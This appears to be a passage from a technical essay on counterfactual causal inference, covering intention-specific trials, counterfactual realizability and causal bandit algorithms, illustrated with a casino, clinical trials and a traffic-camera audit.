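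Gamblers may also answer carelessly, because one who knows that a coin will decide which machine he plays gains nothing by reporting his intention correctly. If a fifth of gamblers answer at random, half of them will be right by luck, so a tenth of all the records will be wrong, and the 0.15 and 0.45 will become 0.18 and 0.42. Clinicians reading files for a trial also lack an incentive to answer carefully, since their answers make no difference to the patient.

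One remedy is to let the answer sometimes decide which machine is played. The experimenter could tell gamblers that the machine they name will be the one they play with probability one in four, and that otherwise a coin will decide. This gives them a reason to answer carefully. The calculation still holds, because the proof in the previous section allows any rule for choosing the executed action that depends only on the intention. However, gamblers may also think for longer, and their answers may then differ from what they would have done unprompted.

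### Leaving some agents alone

The previous section suggested comparing people who intended M1 and then played it with people who play M1 unprompted. To make such a comparison fair, experimenters can leave a random share of agents alone. They don't stop or question these agents, and only note what they do and how it turns out. Because chance decides who is in this group, it has the same mix of circumstances as the rest. If the record is accurate and the interruption changes nothing else, then for every action *i*

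E[Y | interrupted, R = i, X = i] = E[Y_i | I = i] = E[Y | left alone, X = i].

The first equality is the result already proved, applied to agents whose random assignment matches their intention. The second holds because an agent left alone does what it intended. Bareinboim and colleagues derive it from what they call the composition axiom.

In the casino, both sides of the equation should equal 0.15. With a random error rate of e, the interrupted gamblers win at a rate of 0.15 + 0.30e, so the difference between the groups also gives an estimate of e. An easier but less informative check compares how often each machine appears in the records with how often undisturbed gamblers play it. This check would miss questioned gamblers who started choosing as if sober, because they would still name each machine half the time.

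Detecting small errors takes a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an error rate of 13 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experimenter would need about 1,450 gamblers on each side of the comparison. An error rate of 4 per cent would require about 14,000 on each side. These figures are for one machine, and on the interrupted side they include only gamblers whose assignment matched their recorded intention.

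Knox and colleagues derive the same equality as a test of whether stated preferences can stand in for real choices, and they recommend running the test before relying on stated preferences. Their published averages are enough to apply it to the television experiment. Here, "matched" means that the researchers happened to assign the category the viewer had named.

| Programme | Average rating, free choice | Average rating, matched | Would discuss it, free choice | Would discuss it, matched |
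|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's own side | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Opposing side | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Entertainment | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

(The free-choice figures are weighted averages of rounded numbers and could be off by about 0.01.)

Most of the pairs are close. The largest gap in the ratings, 0.04, is for entertainment, and it may come from how the shows were assigned rather than from inaccurate statements. People who chose entertainment for themselves saw the show they picked, whereas the researchers gave the others one of the two entertainment shows at random, so someone who wanted the cooking programme could get *Dirty Jobs*. A failed check therefore shows that the groups differ in some way, but it doesn't identify the difference.

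A check can succeed on averages even when many people don't choose what they said they would. In the row for the opposing side, the averages differ by only 0.01, yet 22 per cent of the people who named that category chose something else when they had the chance, and only about 70 per cent of those who chose it had named it beforehand. Knox and colleagues also asked both groups for their preferences, so close agreement couldn't have ruled out an effect of the question itself. Ruling that out requires a comparison group that wasn't asked.

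The check can also pass when the record contains no information. In Forney and Bareinboim's example, the first physician's patients recover 70 per cent of the time on either drug, whichever one she intended. If an assistant recorded her intentions at random, every average would still be 70 per cent. This would do no harm if she were the only physician, since her intention alone doesn't help to choose between the drugs. But using both physicians' intentions raises the recovery rate to 77.5 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent using only the second physician's. With the random record, that gain would be lost, and the check on the first physician would not detect the loss.

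Even an informative record can match the results from uninterrupted doctors and still give the wrong answer to the agent's question. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients whose doctors intend to give drug A would recover on A, and 50 per cent would recover on B. Suppose too that a tenth of the records showing an intention to give A are wrong, and that those patients recover 60 per cent of the time on A but 90 per cent of the time on B. The average recorded for A is still 60 per cent, the same as for patients whose doctors were left alone, but the average for B is 54 per cent instead of 50. Comparison with the uninterrupted doctors can't reveal this error, because those who intend A never give B.

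## Randomising the action after the intention is recorded

Once the casino's inspectors can record intentions accurately, they need only a small change to their original test. For each gambler they recruit, they

1. record the machine the gambler was about to play (I);
2. toss a coin to choose a machine (X);
3. have the gambler play that machine;
4. write I, X and the result Y on one line of a notebook.

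The inspector has to record the gambler's intention before the coin is tossed. An inspector who already knows that the toss assigned M2 might judge that a hesitant gambler intends to choose M2, and the record would then depend on the toss.

At the end, the inspectors sort the lines by the pair (i, x) and average the results in each group, or cell. If N(i, x) is the number of lines in a cell, the estimate of the intention-specific effect is

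Ê[Y_x | I = i] = (total of Y over the lines with I = i and X = x) / N(i, x).

This estimator is consistent, which means that it converges to the true value as the number of gamblers grows. As long as P(I = i) and π(x | i) are both above zero, the number of gamblers in every cell keeps growing. If the gamblers are also independent draws from one population, the average in each cell converges to E[Y | I = i, X = x] by the law of large numbers, and this equals the counterfactual quantity by the proof given earlier. The inspectors don't need to know the decision mechanism, the payout table or the hidden common causes.

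Here is what the notebook might contain after 400 gamblers, with made-up counts that are typical for the casino's payout table.

| Intended | Played | Gamblers | Wins | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M1 | 98 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| M1 | M2 | 105 | 46 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| M2 | M1 | 101 | 44 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| M2 | M2 | 96 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value. For a win rate p based on n gamblers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Among gamblers who intended to play M1, playing M2 instead raised the win rate by 0.27, with a standard error of 0.06, so chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. The true difference is 0.30.

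An ordinary randomised trial would have used the same gamblers and the same coin, but it would not have recorded the gamblers' intentions, which are in the first column of the notebook. Without that column, M1 has 60 wins in 199 games and M2 has 61 wins in 201, and both win rates round to 0.30.

### How many gamblers the trial needs

With K actions there are K² cells to fill. If the experimenter gives each action the same probability, the cell (i, x) receives about N · P(I = i) / K of the N participants, and its standard error is roughly

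σ · √(K / (N · P(I = i))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in that cell (at most 0.5 when the outcome is a win or a loss). If all intentions are equally common, two machines put a quarter of the participants in each cell and four machines put a sixteenth there. The larger casino therefore needs four times as many gamblers for the same precision.

Estimates are less precise when the intention is rare. In the four-machine casino, someone heading for machine 0 would win 60 per cent of the time on machine 1 and 50 per cent on machine 2. If only 2 per cent of gamblers were heading for machine 0, a trial with 10,000 gamblers would include about 200 of them and assign about 50 to each machine. The estimated difference between machines 1 and 2 would have a standard error of 0.10, as large as the true difference, and the worse machine would have about a 16 per cent chance of coming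 out ahead. If half of all gamblers were heading for machine 0, about 1,250 of them would be assigned to each machine, the standard error would fall to 0.02, and the worse machine would be very unlikely to come out ahead.

The experimenter can use a coin to assign actions but can't control what people intend, so some intentions may be rare. Once the cells for common intentions are full, the experimenter can keep recording intentions but randomise only the people whose intention is rare. The proof still holds because the decision to randomise someone depends only on their intention. This approach makes sense when asking people what they intend costs much less than treating them.

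A trial can be large enough to estimate a hospital's average outcome but far too small to guide a doctor with a rare intention. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate the average outcome under a counterfactual policy fixed in advance. Its estimate weights each intention by how common it is, so rare intentions have large errors but small weights. If outcomes vary equally in every cell, these effects cancel exactly, and the variance of the hospital's estimate is σ²K/N however the intentions are distributed.

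### Adding intentions to a clinical trial

Clinical trials already randomise treatment, so they would only need to add a record of the intended treatment. In Forney and Bareinboim's version, uninvolved clinicians supply the intentions. They call it a heterogeneous-intent trial because different clinicians may intend different drugs for the same patient. Each row of the data contains several clinicians' intentions, the assigned drug and the outcome.

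Researchers can compare patients whose assigned drug matched one clinician's intention with patients whose drug didn't. They can also compute a recovery rate for every combination of clinicians' answers, which can reveal hidden common causes that other comparisons miss.

The two physicians from the previous section provide an example. Half of all patients look well off (S = 1), half ask for a drug they have seen advertised (R = 1), and the two factors are independent. The first physician prescribes drug S XOR R. The second refuses to let requests influence her and prescribes drug S. Neither factor appears in their records. In a trial, each drug cures 70 per cent of patients, but the recovery rates differ once we sort patients by what both physicians would have prescribed:

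| First physician's intended drug | Second physician's intended drug | Recovery on drug 0 | Recovery on drug 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If no hidden factor influenced both the prescriptions and the recoveries, recovery rates would not depend on what the physicians intended to prescribe, and every rate in the table would be 0.70 apart from sampling error. A rate that differs from the trial average is therefore evidence of a hidden common cause. Forney and Bareinboim prove this, assuming that researchers have already adjusted for the factors they recorded.

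The usual test for hidden common causes compares a physician's own results with the trial's. It detects none for the first physician, because her averages match the trial's whichever drug she intends. For example, among patients she would give drug 0, the rate on drug 1 is 0.90 for half and 0.50 for the other half, which averages 0.70. The difference appears only when the second physician's answers split those patients into two groups.

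The test can reveal hidden factors but cannot rule them out. The first physician's prescriptions depend on two hidden factors that both affect recovery, yet all her averages are the same. A trial may find no differences because it did not include a clinician whose habits would reveal them. Differences can also appear by chance, and this becomes more likely as the table grows. With K drugs and m types of clinician there are K^(m+1) cells, so two drugs and two types give 8 cells, while two drugs and five types give 64. This is a practical reason to treat clinicians who decide alike as one type.

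Forney and Bareinboim simulated such a trial with 10,000 patients and three clinicians, using the equations above with some random errors, and their program correctly sorted the clinicians into the two types. They then used the results as the starting point for a program that recommends treatments to ten clinicians of the same two types. They measured loss as the shortfall from the number of recoveries that someone who knew both hidden factors could expect. Over 10,000 patients, prescribing the same drug to everybody would lose about 750 recoveries. Over 1,000 repetitions, a program that used the clinicians' intentions but treated each clinician as a separate type lost 154 on average, and one that grouped clinicians by type lost 68.

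Neither of those two programs used the trial data. Two others first had the ten clinicians say what they would have prescribed in 20 cases from the trial, to match them to the types already found there. One program picked the 20 cases at random, and its loss was 67, not detectably better than 68. The other favoured cases on which clinicians of the same type had agreed and which covered varied combinations of answers, and its loss was 47. So in this simulation, the trial data helped only when the program chose the right cases. The simulated clinicians also responded to everything that normally influenced them, including the patient's request, which a real trial file might omit.

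### Changing the value that one effect receives

In all these trials, the randomly drawn action replaces the intended one everywhere except in the record. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, describe a more general procedure in which the experimenter chooses which effects of a variable receive the substituted value, while the rest receive the value that arose naturally. In a causal diagram, this procedure intervenes on individual arrows leaving the variable, rather than on the variable itself as an ordinary trial does.

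One example concerns software that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. The government's auditors worry that it penalises cars for their colour. A car's colour (X) may affect the ticket (Y) directly, if the software learned a link between colour and speeding from its training data. Colour may also affect the ticket through the car's speed (Z), if pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car in ways that change how fast it goes. The auditors want to measure only the direct effect.

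They could recruit drivers and give them cars of random colours. But this would change the speeds as well as the footage, so the result would mix both effects. Comparing tickets at equal speeds would not reliably separate the two effects, because an unrecorded factor, such as an obstacle on the road, might influence both the speed and the software's decision.

So the auditors leave the traffic alone and edit the video. They take footage of a blue car and use standard software to turn it red. Everyone on the road reacted to a blue car, so its speed is the speed of a blue car, but the ticketing software receives a red one. The ticket rate in this edited footage is therefore an estimate of

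P(Y_{red, Z_blue} = 1 | X = blue),

the chance of a ticket for a car that the software processes as red and that travels at the speed it would have had as a blue car. Subtracting the ticket rate for unedited footage of blue cars leaves the direct effect of the colour. In the example, nothing hidden influences which colour a car has, so the result applies to cars in general and not just to blue ones.

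The method works only if the colour reaches the software through the pixels alone. If the software could also look up the colour in a vehicle register, editing the video would change only part of the colour information it receives. Raghavan and Bareinboim call a variable like the pixels a counterfactual mediator, meaning that it lies between X and one of X's effects, and that effect depends on X only through it. They mention an earlier field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan that used the same idea, in which changing the name on a job application altered the race that an employer perceived but not the applicant's history.

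The gambler's experiment is a special case, in which the slot machine receives the random value and the notebook receives the natural one.

### Which counterfactual distributions an experiment can sample

If an experimenter can do this for one arrow, how many counterfactual questions could experiments answer in total? To make this question precise, Raghavan and Bareinboim start from a causal diagram and a list of physical actions. The list may include picking an individual at random, reading the value of a variable, randomising a variable for all its effects, or randomising it for only some of them. A distribution is realisable, given the diagram and the list, if some sequence of the listed actions draws independent samples from it in every structural causal model that fits the diagram.

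Realisability is about whether someone could collect the data directly, whereas the older notion of identifiability is about whether they could calculate a quantity from the diagram and data they already have.

The main restriction is the physical assumption that each individual can go through each causal mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken drug A can take an antidote and then drug B, but by then the patient may have built up a tolerance, so the second test is in effect a test on somebody else.

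Their algorithm takes a diagram, a list of actions and a distribution, and determines whether an experiment using those actions can sample the distribution. It works through the variables from causes to effects and identifies which inputs the requested quantities require for each mechanism. If one quantity requires a mechanism to receive a variable's natural value and another requires it to receive a fixed value, the algorithm reports failure, because the mechanism runs only once. It also fails if the experiment would need an action that isn't on the list. Otherwise it carries out the randomisations, discards any individual whose random draw differs from the requested value, and records the results for the rest.

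Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the algorithm is correct, meaning that any sample it returns comes from the requested distribution. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that when it reports failure, no other sequence of the listed actions would have succeeded. Completeness is relative to the diagram and the list. If the list includes an action nobody can perform, the algorithm may classify an impossible experiment as feasible. If someone invents a new way to intervene, a request that failed earlier may succeed once that action is added to the list.

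An experimenter who can intervene separately on every arrow in the diagram can use a simple test to check whether a distribution can be sampled. The experimenter lists each requested quantity and everything that feeds into it, then labels each variable with the intervention under which it takes its value. An experiment can sample the distribution if and only if no variable appears under two different labels.

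| Requested together | Can an experiment sample it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended machine, and result on M2 | Yes | The result appears once |
| Result on M1, and result on M2 | No | The result appears under two interventions |
| Intended machine, actual result, and result on M2 | No, for gamblers who played M1 | The result appears as it was and as it would have been |

The last row is the question of the gambler who has lost on M1 and wonders about M2. The row above it is what statisticians, following Paul Holland, call the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the outcomes of two incompatible actions for the same individual. Many writers start from this problem, but Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from the assumption that each mechanism runs once, which shows more exactly where the obstacle lies. The auditors' edited footage can combine the speed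 of a blue car with the ticket decision for a red one because separate mechanisms receive the two incompatible colours.

Another of their examples applies this to an agent's own choice. Each evening, a woman decides whether to use a social media site on her computer or her phone, and she wants to stay within a daily time limit. The company uses what it has learned about her to keep her online for longer. She can note which device she feels like using, log in on a randomly chosen device just to see which advertisements appear, and then choose a device at random again for the rest of the evening. This gives her a joint sample of her inclination, the advertisements on one device, and whether she keeps to her limit on a possibly different device.

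In Raghavan and Bareinboim's invented model of the site, she keeps to her limit on 65 per cent of evenings if she follows her inclination and on 70 per cent if she picks a device at random. This rises to 75 per cent if she chooses the best device for each inclination, and to 80 per cent if she also takes the advertisements into account. The advertisements help because they contain more information about the hidden preferences that the company exploits.

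The same experiment would fail if the company turned each evening's login into a single profile that determined both the advertisements and the distractions. The profile would have to register the computer for one purpose and the phone for the other, but it can register only one of them. Raghavan and Bareinboim illustrate this with two abstract diagrams. The same distribution is realisable in one but not in the other, where two effects share an intermediate step. A formula alone therefore doesn't always determine whether an experiment can sample it, and they list the need for the right diagram as a limitation of the approach.

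The assumption that mechanisms run only once is reasonable for patients and gamblers but not for everything. In their slides for a talk on the paper, Raghavan and Bareinboim exclude simulators and open-source language models, presumably because someone with a copy of the system can restore the starting conditions and run the same case again. The ticketing software looks like another exception, because an auditor could feed it the same clip twice, once with the car in each colour, and observe both decisions. But this works only for the software's part of the process, since nobody can send the same car down the same street again under identical conditions in a different colour.

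### Calculating further quantities from the new data

An experimenter who can't sample a distribution directly may still be able to calculate it from other data. Earlier methods, such as the one in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021), could use only data from observation and ordinary experiments. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) extends these methods to data from experiments such as the casino's or the auditors'.

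The new algorithm breaks the requested quantity into smaller factors and tries to compute each one from each available dataset. It then combines the factors into a formula, or reports failure if it can't compute one of them. This algorithm is also complete, so a failure means that the diagram and the datasets don't determine the answer. One quantity it adds is the direct effect of a car's colour, which the edited footage determines but ordinary data don't when something hidden influences both the speed and the ticket.

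The 2026 paper also shows that if a quantity is not realisable even for an experimenter who can intervene separately on every arrow, no combination of data from realisable experiments determines it unless the analyst adds assumptions about the form of the functions in the model. Without such assumptions, calculation can replace only experiments that somebody could have run. This result generalises the earlier finding about the gambler who lost on M1 and wonders about M2.

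For questions beyond that limit, we can only narrow the range of possible answers. The four-machine casino shows how much a record of intentions can help. Suppose a gambler was heading for machine 0, played it and lost, and now asks whether he would have won on machine 1. Ordinary records and an ordinary trial can't narrow the answer. They fix only the sum of three unknown win rates on machine 1, at 1.40, so the rate for gamblers like him could be anything from 0 to 1. His chance of having won on machine 1 could therefore be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

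With intentions on record, the inspectors know that 60 out of every 100 gamblers heading for machine 0 would win on machine 1. They also know that 20 of the 100 would win on machine 0 and 80 would lose. Of the 60 who would win on machine 1, at most 20 can be among the winners on machine 0, so at least 40 must be among the 80 losers. At most, all 60 are among them. The gambler's chance of having won on machine 1 is thus between 40/80 and 60/80, or 50 and 75 per cent. In general, if w is the win rate on the other machine among people with his intention, and l is the share of them who lose on the machine they intended, the range runs from

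max(0, (w − (1 − l)) / l) to min(1, w / l).

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that these limits are the tightest possible for this kind of data when only the action and the outcome are recorded.

They tested the narrowing on simulated data from a version of the traffic-camera example with three car colours, drawing 10,000 samples from each distribution. Data from counterfactual randomisation gave a clearly narrower range than ordinary data for a question about individual tickets that no experiment can settle. The range for the direct effect of colour, which data from counterfactual randomisation determine, narrowed towards the true value. Five randomly generated models gave similar results.

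A trial that records intentions has less advantage over ordinary data when there are only two actions. Raghavan and Bareinboim give a formula for the range that observation and an ordinary trial allow, and they describe it as tight. For the gambler who lost on M1 in the original casino, the formula puts the chance that they would have won on M2 between 0 and 71 per cent. But the subtraction that produced the 0.45 earlier used only the same two sources, and it narrows the range to 35 to 53 per cent. A trial that records intentions also gives 35 to 53 per cent. The formula therefore exaggerates what recording intentions adds when there are two actions, although it is right about the four-machine casino.

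The same reservation applies to their last example, a treatment programme for drug addiction that can offer people counselling or not. The programme scores each kind of participant by whether counselling would help them, harm them or make no difference. No experiment can determine the average score exactly, because it depends on how the same person would do both with and without counselling. In the simulated data, the average for the whole population could be anywhere from −1.3 to 1.6, so it is unclear whether counselling does more good than harm. The range was 5.7 to 11.6 among people who would not normally have received counselling, and −2.5 to −0.1 among those who would have. The programme should therefore offer counselling to exactly the people who would otherwise have gone without it. Since there are only two options, both ranges could have been calculated from ordinary records and an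 ordinary trial of the same population. To use the ranges, the programme would still have to record whether each new participant would normally receive counselling.

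## Choosing by intention-specific outcomes

A gambler with a copy of the inspectors' notebook can use it to choose a machine. If he notices that he is about to play M1, he looks up the gamblers who also intended to play M1. They won 16 per cent of the time on M1 and 44 per cent on M2, so he plays M2. In general, an agent who notices the intention *i* should execute

the action x that maximises E[Y_x | I = i].

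Bareinboim and colleagues named this rule the regret decision criterion in 2015, because the agent considers before acting whether it would do better to act against its intuition. In 2026 Bareinboim and colleagues renamed it the counterfactual decision criterion. The usual bandit rule instead maximises E[Y_x], so it recommends the same action to everyone.

The new rule can favour either following intuition or going against it. Gamblers who use it reverse their intentions only because this casino pays less on the machines they are drawn to. A doctor who makes the same comparison will follow her hunches if they are good.

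### When the intention improves the choice

Choosing in this way is never worse, on average, than the best policy that ignores intentions. To prove this, let m(i) be the highest of the averages E[Y_x | I = i] for the intention *i*. An agent who follows the rule gets

Σ_i P(I = i) · m(i),

while an agent who always executes x gets

E[Y_x] = Σ_i P(I = i) · E[Y_x | I = i].

Each term of the second sum is at most as large as the matching term of the first, so the second sum can't be larger. Picking an action at random, regardless of the intention, averages several such sums, so it can't do better either. Bareinboim and colleagues reach the same result by treating a policy that ignores the intention as a special case of a counterfactual policy. Always taking the intended action is another special case, so the rule is also never worse than acting on intuition.

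If x* is the best single action, the gain from using the intention is

Σ_i P(I = i) · (m(i) − E[Y_x* | I = i]).

No term is negative, so the gain is zero exactly when x* is a best action for every intention that occurs. In the casino, the gain is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. In the second payout table from 2015, reversing every intention also wins 45 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for always playing M2.

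The 2026 theorem gives a narrower condition for equality, the absence of a hidden common cause. Skalnes notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, since equality also holds in the extreme case where the outcome never varies. The clinic from the first section is a less trivial example. Age is a hidden common cause there, but treatment 0 is never worse than treatment 1, so choosing by the physician's intention can't do better than always prescribing treatment 0.

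### Learning the averages while playing

The theorem compares agents who already know the averages. An agent who has to learn them gets worse outcomes while experimenting. In the inspectors' trial, 400 gamblers played machines chosen by coin toss and won 30 per cent of the time instead of the 45 per cent that was possible, an expected loss of 60 wins. Bandit algorithms reduce this loss by choosing the better action more often as evidence accumulates. Researchers measure their performance by regret, the total shortfall from the best possible choices.

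Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm of this kind. It keeps a probability distribution over each machine's possible win rates, based on that machine's wins and losses so far. Before each play, it draws one value at random from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. A machine with a short record has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be played again. As a machine's record grows, its draws settle near its true win rate.

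Bareinboim and colleagues compared three versions. The standard version keeps one record per machine. The second keeps a separate record for each pair of intended and executed machines, and draws only from the records for the current intention. The third, Causal Thompson Sampling, builds on the second by starting with the payout rates from the casino floor for pairs where intention and action match, so it learns only the rates for pairs where they differ. It also favours the machine with the higher current estimate by reducing the other machine's draw. If the estimates for a gambler who intends to play M1 are 0.15 on M1 and 0.45 on M2, the difference is 0.30, so the algorithm multiplies the draw for M1 by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 before comparing the two draws.

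They measured regret over 1,000 rounds of 1,000 plays each, against a player who knew whether the gambler was drunk and whether the lights were blinking. Under both payout tables, that player would always do the opposite of what the gambler intended, so an algorithm given only the intention could in principle do as well.

| Version of Thompson sampling | Mean regret, casino | Mean regret, second payout table |
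|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| With the intention | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal (intention, floor data and weighting) | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the algorithm uses the intention, so the drop from 150.47 to 11.03 measures how much using it reduces regret. The standard algorithm's figure agrees with the payout table, since losing 0.15 on each of 1,000 plays comes to 150. In the second example, always playing M2 would give a regret of 75 and always playing M1 would give 100. A regret of 83.56 therefore corresponds to playing M1 about a third of the time, which is plausible when the two machines' averages differ by only 0.025.

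The last two rows differ in both the floor data and the weighting, so the improvement from 11.03 to 0.94 can't be credited to the data alone. The 0.94 is only about two standard errors from zero. Regret was higher in the second example, where disobeying gains 0.20 or 0.15 instead of 0.30 and a learner needs more plays to detect the difference.

The two improvements also have different effects over time. In the casino, standard Thompson sampling would lose about 1,500 wins over 10,000 plays, because the machines' overall averages are equal. For an algorithm that uses the intention, most of the lost wins come early, while it is still learning, and floor data shorten that period.

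Ignoring the intention can reduce winnings by more than it does in the casino. Suppose that two intentions are equally common and that each machine pays out exactly when the gambler intended to play the other one. The rule then wins every time, while any fixed choice wins only half the time and so loses 0.5 per play relative to the rule. Bareinboim and colleagues state that such a case exists, but for its construction they refer to the casino, where the loss is only 0.15.

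Using the intention also has a drawback. In 2026 they adapted another standard algorithm, UCB, which adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's average and picks the action with the highest total. Their version runs a separate copy for each intention. Its worst-case limit on regret after T plays is proportional to K√(T log T), where K is the number of actions. The limit for ordinary UCB, measured against the best single action, is smaller by a factor of √K. With four machines, splitting the records by intention therefore doubles the limit, and it brings no benefit if the intention is uninformative.

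### Is the intention just another context?

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's age, and learns the best action for each value. The second version of Thompson sampling uses the intention as this information. One could therefore object that the proposal is a contextual bandit with an unusual context, and that describing it in terms of counterfactuals adds nothing.

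Bareinboim and colleagues anticipated the objection, answering in 2015 that not every variable can legitimately serve as context. Choosing one normally requires a deep understanding of how the data arise, they argued, but the agent's intended action qualifies in their setting. In 2026, Bareinboim and colleagues added that an ordinary context is the same whether or not anyone intervenes, whereas the intended action exists only when agents act naturally, and an intervention replaces it. They also pointed out that the intended action is available as a context only because somebody interrupted the agent and recorded it, while standard algorithms discard it.

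The objection is correct about the algorithms. Once the intention is recorded, the learner can treat it like any other column, and the guarantee for the new version of UCB comes from adding up the guarantees for ordinary copies of UCB. The first point from 2026 is also weaker than it sounds, because the gamblers whom the inspectors sent to random machines still had intentions. The second point is about where the column comes from, which doesn't change the problem of learning from it.

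The causal analysis helps in deciding what to record. A learner at the casino who could see only the lights would win 35 per cent of the time by playing M2 when they are steady and M1 when they blink. A learner who could see only whether gamblers were drunk would gain nothing, because each machine pays 30 per cent to both sober and drunk gamblers. A learner who could see the intention could win 45 per cent of the time, even without knowing about either factor, because the intention combines both.

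It also determines how the learner may use old records. Under steady lights, everyone who chooses M1 is sober, and they win 10 per cent of the time. But if a learner sent all gamblers to M1 under steady lights, they would win 25 per cent of the time. Even records that included the lights would therefore mislead a learner that used the lights as context. This supports the 2015 reply, but only for data from other people's free choices. A learner that picks the actions itself can safely use any context that is fixed before it acts.

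Floor records are safe to use when the intention is the context, because the success rate of people who chose *i* is exactly E[Y_i | I = i]. The records don't need a separate column for the intention, since undisturbed people did what they intended. An ordinary contextual bandit can't use records that omit its context in this way, because the recorded actions don't reveal that context.

### Combining three kinds of data

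Forney and colleagues extended this use of existing data to trial results. Their learner starts with floor records and the results of an ordinary trial, then adds its own plays, recording the intention, action and outcome of each. For each machine, the trial gives one equation relating the payouts under different intentions, so the learner can calculate one payout from the others or check it against them.

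Take machine 1 in the four-machine casino, where the three win rates missing from the floor records add up to 1.40. If the learner's own plays suggest 0.30 for gamblers heading for machine 2 and 0.50 for those heading for machine 3, the rate for those heading for machine 0 must be

1.40 − 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.60.

The learner can work this out before it has sent anyone who intended to choose machine 0 to machine 1. Forney and colleagues call this cross-intent learning. Any error in the other estimates carries over to this one.

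They also propose cross-arm learning, which estimates the same payout by comparing machine 1 with another machine under the same intention. Algebraically, this is the cross-intent formula, except that it infers the share of gamblers with that intention from the other machine's payouts. A learner that records intentions can count that share directly, so this step seems to add little.

The learner then averages its direct estimate with the two calculated ones, giving more weight to estimates with a smaller variance. The weights are rough, and Forney and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic. They measure the uncertainty of a cross-intent estimate by the average variance of the numbers that go into it. But when intentions are equally common, the errors add up, and with four machines the true variance is three times that average, so the cross-intent estimate gets too much weight.

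The method still worked well in simulations of 3,000 plays, repeated 1,000 times. In the four-machine casino, its mean regret was 42.23, against 65.04 for a learner that used the intention and the floor records but not the trial. In the other main example, one machine had the highest average payout in the trial but was the best choice for only one of the four intentions. There, the method's regret was 36.91, against 64.70 for the learner without the trial. These comparisons measure the value of the trial results together with the method for combining them. A gambler in the four-machine casino can win 60 per cent of the time by choosing the right machine for each intention, and 40 per cent by always playing the same machine, a difference of about 600 wins over 3,000 plays.

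Adding the trial therefore produced a one-time gain of about 23 to 28 wins. That is a small gain for a casino visitor, but it may be worthwhile when each early mistake puts a patient on the wrong drug. As before, all the data must describe the same population.

### Decisions in sequence

Many decisions come in a series, where one action changes the situation for the next. Bareinboim and colleagues consider a shop manager who repeatedly decides whether to restock. The state s is the current stock. A counterfactual policy, now written π(x | s, i), selects the executed action x based on both the state and the manager's intention i. Standard planning and learning methods apply if the pair (s, i) is treated as an enlarged state. The best such policy is again never worse than the best policy that uses the state alone.

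In their invented shop, reversing the manager's decision brings an expected reward of 0.9 at each step and following it brings 0.1, whatever the stock. They simulated 5,000 episodes of ten decisions each and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. A learner that used only the stock kept losing reward at a steady rate, while the total losses of a learner that also used the manager's intention levelled off.

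As noted earlier, overriding the turn signal may change how the driver then moves the wheel. The altered intention is the right one to use when choosing a policy, because the driver will react to the same overrides whenever the policy is in force. Skalnes shows that the log is enough to evaluate a policy that overrides both actions, since it records how often the driver signals each way, how often he then turns each way after the override, and how often the trip ends without a crash.

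The enlarged state is sufficient only if the hidden factors are drawn afresh at each step, as Bareinboim and colleagues assume. If a driver's tiredness lasted all evening, for example, his earlier intentions would give more information about it, which a policy based only on the current state and intention would miss.

### Human input and autonomy

A policy that depends on the manager's intention cannot run the shop without a manager. Software that restocks from the stock level alone could run the shop by itself, but in this example it would earn less. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality. They propose hybrid policies, which switch between using and ignoring the human's intention, with a limit on how often they may use it. An autonomous car, for instance, might ask for the driver's input during at most 10 per cent of the driving time. The switch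 depends only on the current state, so the system has to choose whether to ask before it has any information about the human's intention.

In their simulation, a system that could use the intention 10 per cent of the time did only slightly better than a fully autonomous one. At 50 per cent it did better than at 10 per cent, and at 90 per cent it came close to the best counterfactual policy. They conclude that the system should keep using human intuition even after it has finished learning, as long as the human has access to information about the task.

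This conclusion is too broad, because information about the task is valuable only if it changes which action is best. The physician in the clinic knows something about her patients' ages, but a system that always prescribed treatment 0 would lose nothing by ignoring her. The human also has little authority here, despite being in the loop. Under the best policy for the shop, the software consults the manager at every step and then does the opposite of what he wants. His intention serves as a measurement of hidden conditions, so a sensor that measured them directly could replace him. The policy also assumes that he will keep forming intentions as before, but he might stop once he notices that the software always reverses them.

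### Sending different values to different mechanisms

All the policies so far choose one action, which then affects everything downstream. Park and Lee (2026), in *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, give the learner more options by letting it send different values of a variable to different mechanisms, as described in the previous section. Each option specifies which value each mechanism receives, and the learner doesn't condition on an intended action.

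The motivating example is a hospital where a physician and an AI tool both assess a patient's account of their health. An ordinary intervention would change the account for both. With a standardised reporting form, the hospital could let the physician hear the patient's own words while the tool receives a reworded version. The learner then tries different combinations and keeps those with the best outcomes.

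The best action in the larger set is never worse than the best ordinary intervention, because sending the same value to everyone remains an option. It can be much better. Suppose a patient has each of two hidden conditions with probability one half, independently. The physician assesses the first condition correctly when given the patient's own words, and the tool assesses the second correctly when given the standard form. Given the other version, each reports that the condition is absent. Treatment succeeds exactly when both assessments are right. Giving both the same version therefore succeeds half the time, while giving each the version it needs succeeds every time. Replacing either assessment with a fixed answer wouldn't help, because a fixed answer is right only half the time.

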